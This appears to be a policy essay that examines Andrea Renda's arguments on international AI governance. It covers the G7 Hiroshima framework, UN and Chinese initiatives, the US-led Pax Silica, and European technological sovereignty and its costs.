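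A better argument for the framework is that it can make binding laws easier to follow. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), a Forum for Cooperation on AI paper that Renda wrote with six others, gives an example. It discusses a draft report, *Decoding AI Governance*, which sorts AI policies into layers, from the most abstract to the most specific. The draft counts 15 layers in 2025, up from eight in 2020. It calls a policy an "anchor" if others build on it and a "hook" if it connects to another layer or subject. The Hiroshima framework is an anchor for policies on identifying and managing risk, and a hook when someone connects it to the AI Act's transparency duties.

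A developer that describes its model's abilities and limits for a voluntary Hiroshima report has already gathered some of the information the AI Act requires it to give companies that build on the model. However, the report does not fulfil that legal duty, and the Act does not oblige the AI Office to accept it as proof of compliance.

The draft concludes that AI governance can stay coherent if its parts connect well, even if they never converge. Kerry and colleagues took a similar view in 2021, when they said that cooperation should not mean complete harmonisation.

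Tanner and colleagues also summarise the forum's April 2026 dialogue on the draft. The speakers are anonymous, so none of their remarks can be attributed to Renda. The speakers saw the OECD principles and definition as among the closest things to a universal anchor, but warned that calling too many policies anchors would make the label useless. One participant separated two goals that people often confuse, saying that computer systems need common formats to exchange information, whereas laws only need to be compatible, so governments can keep their political differences.

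Some participants also worried that harmonisation could settle at the lowest common denominator. Some thought the technical standards written for the AI Act might become the global benchmark in practice, through a process that organisations outside the EU find hard to influence. That would be a version of the Brussels effect, produced by the standards that Kerry and colleagues had hoped allies would write together.

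### Ministers and leaders

The Hiroshima framework has had more support from G7 ministers than from their leaders. On 29 May 2026, the day after the new version launched, the digital ministers commended it in a declaration, calling it a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making companies' approaches to AI risk more consistent (G7, 2026).

Less than three weeks later the leaders met in Évian, France. The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) has one paragraph on AI, in which the leaders ask finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the technology's risks and opportunities, and ask cybersecurity experts to share more information. The statement does not mention Hiroshima. The leaders' commitments on the digital economy that van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) collected in *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met* deal mostly with protecting children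 online and do not mention Hiroshima either.

The G7 leaders' interest had been fading for some time. At their 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, they still promised to use the results of the Hiroshima process to build trust in AI. But Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, found that the leaders concentrated on growth and adoption and mostly left out the governance of the most advanced models.

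At Évian, the G7 leaders agreed to share data and develop common standards for assessing AI models, according to Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. They also held a session with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Bitter reports that three days before the summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without advance notice. Renda and his co-authors had asked governments in 2021 to coordinate before acting at home, but the order showed that a US decision could cut off users in every allied country overnight.

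After G7 ministers met online on 20 October 2026, the French chair's statement listed the framework among the existing projects that the G7 should use to deal with risks from advanced models. Akinai reports that the statement also raised the possibility of a new high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on such models, but the ministers did not decide to create one. The United States, which along with the EU let the TTC lapse, will take over the G7 presidency in 2027 and set the agenda.

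## Global institutions and European technology under US–China rivalry

The OECD and the G7 leave out most of the world's governments, including China's. In 2023 UN secretary-general António Guterres and three founders of OpenAI called for a global body to oversee the most advanced AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear watchdog. Renda has argued against this in two papers with Cameron Kerry, Joshua Meltzer and Andrew Wyckoff.

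Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2024) wrote *Should the UN govern global AI?* in response to the UN's AI advisory body, which wanted a global framework but had not decided whether one institution or several should run it. They gave the UN an "essential role" because it can bring together more countries than the OECD or the G7. But they did not want it to displace other efforts, and they rejected a single governing body as a goal for the foreseeable future. They pointed out that setting up bodies like the IAEA took decades and several treaties.

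A year later, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, called attempts to consolidate AI governance "premature and ill-suited". One reason is that nobody yet knows exactly what there is to govern. Developers were surprised by how well language models could write code, and models keep changing after release as other companies train them further. Governments could spend years negotiating a treaty, and the risks it covers could change before they ratify it.

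The other reason is political. AI that predicts how proteins fold can help discover drugs or develop biological weapons, so governments treat advanced AI as a security matter. The authors therefore expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies, and less agreement in larger groups. The United States and China each supported the other's UN resolution on AI, but their direct cooperation has been narrow and mostly about preventing autonomous weapons from starting an unintended conflict. Limits on military AI are a special case, because no wider agreement is possible until the two countries agree.

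### The internet analogy

Kerry and colleagues compare distributed governance, meaning many linked institutions instead of one central body, to the internet. If one cable fails, data can still travel between hubs by another route. Similarly, if one forum stalls, another can continue its work. Forums can also try different approaches at the same time, creating natural experiments, some of which will succeed and some fail.

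The EU–US Trade and Technology Council (TTC) planned an AI code of conduct but never issued it. The authors trace the code the G7 adopted in 2023 back to that plan, by way of voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies. If a single central body had stalled in the same way, no other body could have taken over its work.

The authors also cite Metcalfe's law, under which the value of a network grows with the square of the number of points it connects, because *n* points can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Five institutions can form 10 pairs, and ten can form 45. But to connect institutions, officials have to attend the meetings and keep the documents compatible, which is much easier for the US State Department than for a small country's digital ministry.

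Kerry and colleagues cite ICANN, the nonprofit that manages internet domain names with little government involvement, as evidence that such a system can last. Kerry helped redesign its governance, first as a US official and then as a lawyer. He and his colleagues admit that the comparison has limits. AI governance raises much broader questions of public policy than connecting computers does, so it needs more policymakers and a wider range of other participants. The internet also magnified the spread of harmful information, and engineers had to add security and privacy protections later.

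Another difficulty is that internet traffic can switch routes only because every hub uses the same protocols. The nearest equivalents in AI are shared definitions and technical standards, and institutions that share neither are more rivals than backups for each other. The authors consider standards work perhaps the most advanced part of international cooperation. The main joint committee of the two largest standards bodies has members from 59 countries.

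### The case for a more unified structure

Supporters of a larger UN role worry that the existing network leaves out many countries. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, written for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) cite 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide but say that 118 countries are excluded from the international ones. They argue that rules made by clubs or markets will reflect the power of the few countries and companies that lead in AI. A patchwork of national laws also raises the cost of compliance, creates loopholes and erodes public trust.

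They propose a single framework agreement with six annexes. One annex would set minimum documentation requirements and give countries templates for recognising one another's checks. Another would widen access to computing power, data and skills. They say cooperation on climate change, migration and pandemics advanced only after governments had brought scattered initiatives into agreements of this kind.

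Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, stresses legitimacy. Many of these countries have struggled to change international tax and debt systems that they consider unfair. Oweke says in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that they see the UN as a way to avoid becoming dependent on AI technology and rules they did not help develop.

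The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends overlapping bodies with none in overall charge, but lists gaps, incoherence and redundancy among the drawbacks. Renda and his co-authors consider redundancy a strength. The Carnegie paper also warns of forum shopping, in which governments take an issue to whichever body suits them, and of governments creating new bodies to undermine existing ones.

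Kerry and colleagues concede that divergent laws raise costs and let companies exploit the weakest rules, and that poorer countries need a larger role in standards bodies and in the G7's projects. But they argue that bureaucracy and geopolitical tension would slow a centralised structure. For example, when the UN's advisory body proposed that the UN Secretariat manage a fund for building AI capacity, the General Assembly did not support the proposal and called for international partnerships instead.

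This is a good reply to anyone who wants an IAEA for AI. It is weaker against Camelli and de Mooij, whose proposed agreement would leave national laws in place and could coexist with the OECD and the G7. They want governments to negotiate a common text soon, while Renda and his co-authors would let smaller groups experiment first. Waiting disadvantages governments that already belong to those groups the least.

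### Geneva, Shanghai and Washington in 2026

On 6 and 7 July 2026, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls it the first meeting dedicated to the subject for all UN members. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Forum for Cooperation on AI paper that Renda co-wrote, reports that the preparations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

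The Dialogue could not settle that difference. Camelli and de Mooij note that it is a forum for discussion, not negotiation, and that the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget. A new UN scientific panel of 40 experts presented its first report in Geneva, but its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

This is close to the role that Renda and his co-authors wanted for the UN in 2024, so Geneva is little evidence of how a more powerful body would perform. A more important decision will come when governments review the agreement that created the Dialogue and the panel, which Oweke expects between October 2027 and August 2028. They could add formal negotiations or end the UN's AI mandate.

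Nine days after the Geneva meeting, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based in Shanghai. China proposed the organisation, and its other founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua. *Foreign Ministry: More Countries Welcome to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization* (Cao and Sun, 2026), also from Xinhua, reports that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

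The August paper that Renda co-wrote also summarises a 23 July discussion among anonymous participants, separately from the authors' own briefing. Some participants dismissed WAICO as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments, and said it had no Western members and few African ones. The claim about Africa is doubtful. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, citing Reuters, counts ten African states among the first signatories, and Fudan University (2026) reports that Togo, Sudan and Tanzania signed on 31 July.

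The criticism about commitments is fairer, because the aims that Xinhua lists, such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, are as general as the OECD principles. But China says WAICO will concentrate on practical cooperation and building capacity in developing countries, which is what governments ranked first in the UN consultation. The organisation could therefore attract members without offering distinctive rules.

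The United States leads a different group, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Tanner and colleagues report that several participants in the July discussion asked what Pax Silica offered, since it had published no framework or roadmap. Some also feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would make AI governance look like a choice between two camps. Kazakhstan, however, has joined both groups.

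The Trump administration has kept its domestic policy largely voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release, and rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues note in their own briefing that the order states no purpose for this access beyond identifying which models it covers, and does not directly mention testing. Voluntary domestic rules did not guarantee foreign users continued access. After the government's hold on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, participants said, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to advanced American models.

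Renda and his co-authors were right in 2025 that agreement between the United States and China would stay narrow. They were less right about allies, who cooperated less deeply in 2026 than the theory suggests. The G7 leaders left the Hiroshima process out of their texts at Évian, and Pax Silica is mainly about supply chains. The successes that participants named were fairly technical, such as the first European standard from the committee supporting the AI Act and shared principles on the risks of generative AI to minors. These successes lend some support to distributed governance, but they fall far short of an effective system of rules for advanced AI.

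### Who owns the technology

The Fable 5 episode illustrates another of Renda's arguments, that rules carry less weight when others own the technology. In the 2025 interview with Funcas, he said that American companies supply over 80 per cent of Europe's cloud services and that around 95 per cent of the AI models Europeans use come from the United States. He said this would not be a problem "if the U.S. remained a friendly ally", and mentioned Elon Musk's comments about possibly disabling Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service, in Europe.

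Suppose a French hospital runs its appointments on an American model in an American cloud. The EU can fine the supplier for breaking European rules, but cannot force it to stay. If the hospital has no replacement, regulators may hesitate to enforce the rules. The supplier also decides technical details that affect whether a rule works, such as what the system records and who can inspect it.

Bômont and von der Brelie (2026), researchers at the EU's security institute, reach a similar conclusion in *Autonomy through partnerships*, which examines 199 EU-led digital initiatives around the world. They found that reliance on foreign technology weakens the EU in negotiations, and that getting other countries to align with its rules does not secure influence without capital, infrastructure and companies. They still consider regulation the anchor of the EU's global digital influence, particularly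 with countries that want access to its market.

Renda's cloud figure is plausible. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70 per cent of the European market and European providers hold about 15 per cent, down from 29 per cent in 2017, according to DC Post MEA's *European Cloud Providers Maintain Market Share Despite US Hyperscalers' Dominance*, using Synergy Research Group data. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* attributes the rest to smaller American and Asian companies, so the American share is between 70 and 85 per cent. It exceeds 80 per cent only if American companies hold more than two-thirds of that remainder.

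The figure for AI models is harder to confirm. Bria, Timmers and Gernone (2025), in *EuroStack*, report that since 2017 the United States has developed 70 per cent of foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, and China 15 per cent. But these figures count the models developed, while Renda was talking about the models Europeans use. A few popular American models could account for 95 per cent of use, but the count does not show that they do. Participants in the July 2026 discussion also said several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable, so the American share of use may have fallen since the interview.

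### A semi-open European stack

Renda told Funcas that complete technological sovereignty is unachievable, technically and economically, and that Europe should concentrate on its critical dependencies, such as cloud infrastructure and AI models. Bria and colleagues, whose report lists Renda as a contributing expert, likewise call full self-sufficiency "neither feasible nor desirable". They still propose a European technology stack, the layers a digital service depends on, from chips and networks to cloud, data and AI models. Their plan would cost €300 billion over ten years.

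According to FEPS, the stack Renda proposed in 2022 was to be both "self-standing" and semi-open. This suggests that Europe should be able to run essential services on its own while still using foreign products and working with partners.

China seeks much tighter control through the autonomous stack. Nogarede reports that Renda contrasted this stack with traditional laws. Under such laws, a regulator usually tells companies what to do and then looks for violations. A government that controls the infrastructure can build the rule into the system, making it hard to break.

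Europe could use the same method, for example by requiring public-sector AI to run on a platform that automatically keeps the logs the law demands. But a government can build in censorship just as easily, and China already requires AI-generated content to conform to Communist Party doctrine. A semi-open stack offers some protection against this because people can switch to outside products, but that also means the stack cannot enforce rules as completely.

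In *Towards a European Large-Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence*, Renda (2024) proposed building up European capability by combining several existing ideas. These include a "CERN for AI" to serve scientists, named after the European particle physics laboratory, and a public fund for open digital infrastructure. The goal is to have advanced, trustworthy AI in use across European science, industry and public services by 2035.

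The organisation would resemble the system Renda favours for global governance, with research groups and test sites spread across Europe, but unlike that system it would have central management. Its leaders would fund several lines of research at once, since nobody can know beforehand which will work.

Renda put the initiative's cost at €100–120 billion over seven years, or roughly €14–17 billion a year. By the paper's figures, private investment in AI in 2023 was about €5.5 billion in the EU and €62.5 billion in the United States. The initiative's annual spending would therefore be about three times the EU figure but far below the American one. Member states and private foundations could provide some of the money.

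The plan has a weakness that Renda identified in 2019, when he decided against proposing a mission for AI alone because AI development had no obvious milestones. "Trustworthy AI by 2035" does not solve that problem, and the 2024 paper says the details still have to be worked out. Renda also repeated the view of some European researchers that their American counterparts had lost interest in AI reasoning, which gave Europe an opening. By February 2025, he and his co-authors were describing new reasoning models from OpenAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China.

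According to Renda, the Commission took up the idea in its Competitiveness Compass, a 2025 economic strategy. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, supports the resulting plan, a "CERN for AI" known as RAISE, but warns that without focus it could become "everything and nothing at once" (Centre for Future Generations' *the RAISE trilemma*). Renda has also expressed doubts about the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres. In November 2025 he and Nicoleta Kyosovska of CEPS asked whether they would be "cathedrals in the desert", according to AISB's *Food for thought* (2025). In 2024 he had called access to computing power only a first step, because companies also need data, talent and capital.

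### Cost and protectionism

Europe could spend heavily on its own technology and still depend on American companies. By June 2026 the Commission had proposed a Tech Sovereignty Package, which aims to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity by 2035 and reduce the public sector's reliance on American cloud services. Blancato's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package Policy Brief* supports the package but warns that making data centres easier to build in Europe could strengthen the lead of American cloud companies, which already spend hundreds of billions on them. A rule requiring public bodies to buy European would prevent some of this, but the Commission left it out to avoid American retaliation.

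Under the proposal, American providers could still host public data at the lowest of four security levels. Only about 1 per cent of public-sector data would require full EU control. Energy already costs more in Europe than in the United States or China, and new data centres could push prices higher. According to Blancato, the EU's earlier attempt to subsidise chip factories had little effect because there was no strong European market for their products.

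On cost, Renda says the EU should compare the price of the initiative with its likely return and with the cost of doing nothing. The 2024 paper lists what to compare, including whether trustworthy AI would be more expensive and reach the market later, but does not estimate these costs. On protectionism, Renda would let non-European partners join selected research projects. This would make the initiative less exclusive, but it does not settle whether a French ministry, for example, should pay more for a European cloud.

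Renda's institute, CEPS, argued in a 2025 commentary that the EU should make full use of its existing regulatory expertise, since complete industrial self-reliance is impossible. This would be much cheaper, but it depends on other countries continuing to follow European rules, which Renda had warned against taking for granted.

Pax Silica shows how difficult it is to be semi-open on favourable terms. France described the initiative as colonisation, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, and critics said that joining would tie Europe to an American-defined AI stack. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as a contribution to European technological sovereignty. Europe had good reason to join, because it does not make enough advanced chips to manage without foreign suppliers. Agence Europe's *EU member states set to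 authorise Commission to have EU join US Pax Silica semiconductor initiative* reported that, before signing, the Commission planned to ask Washington to confirm that the EU would have access to advanced chips without export restrictions. The declaration is not legally binding, so it leaves the EU free to keep its own rules but gives it no enforceable right to the chips.
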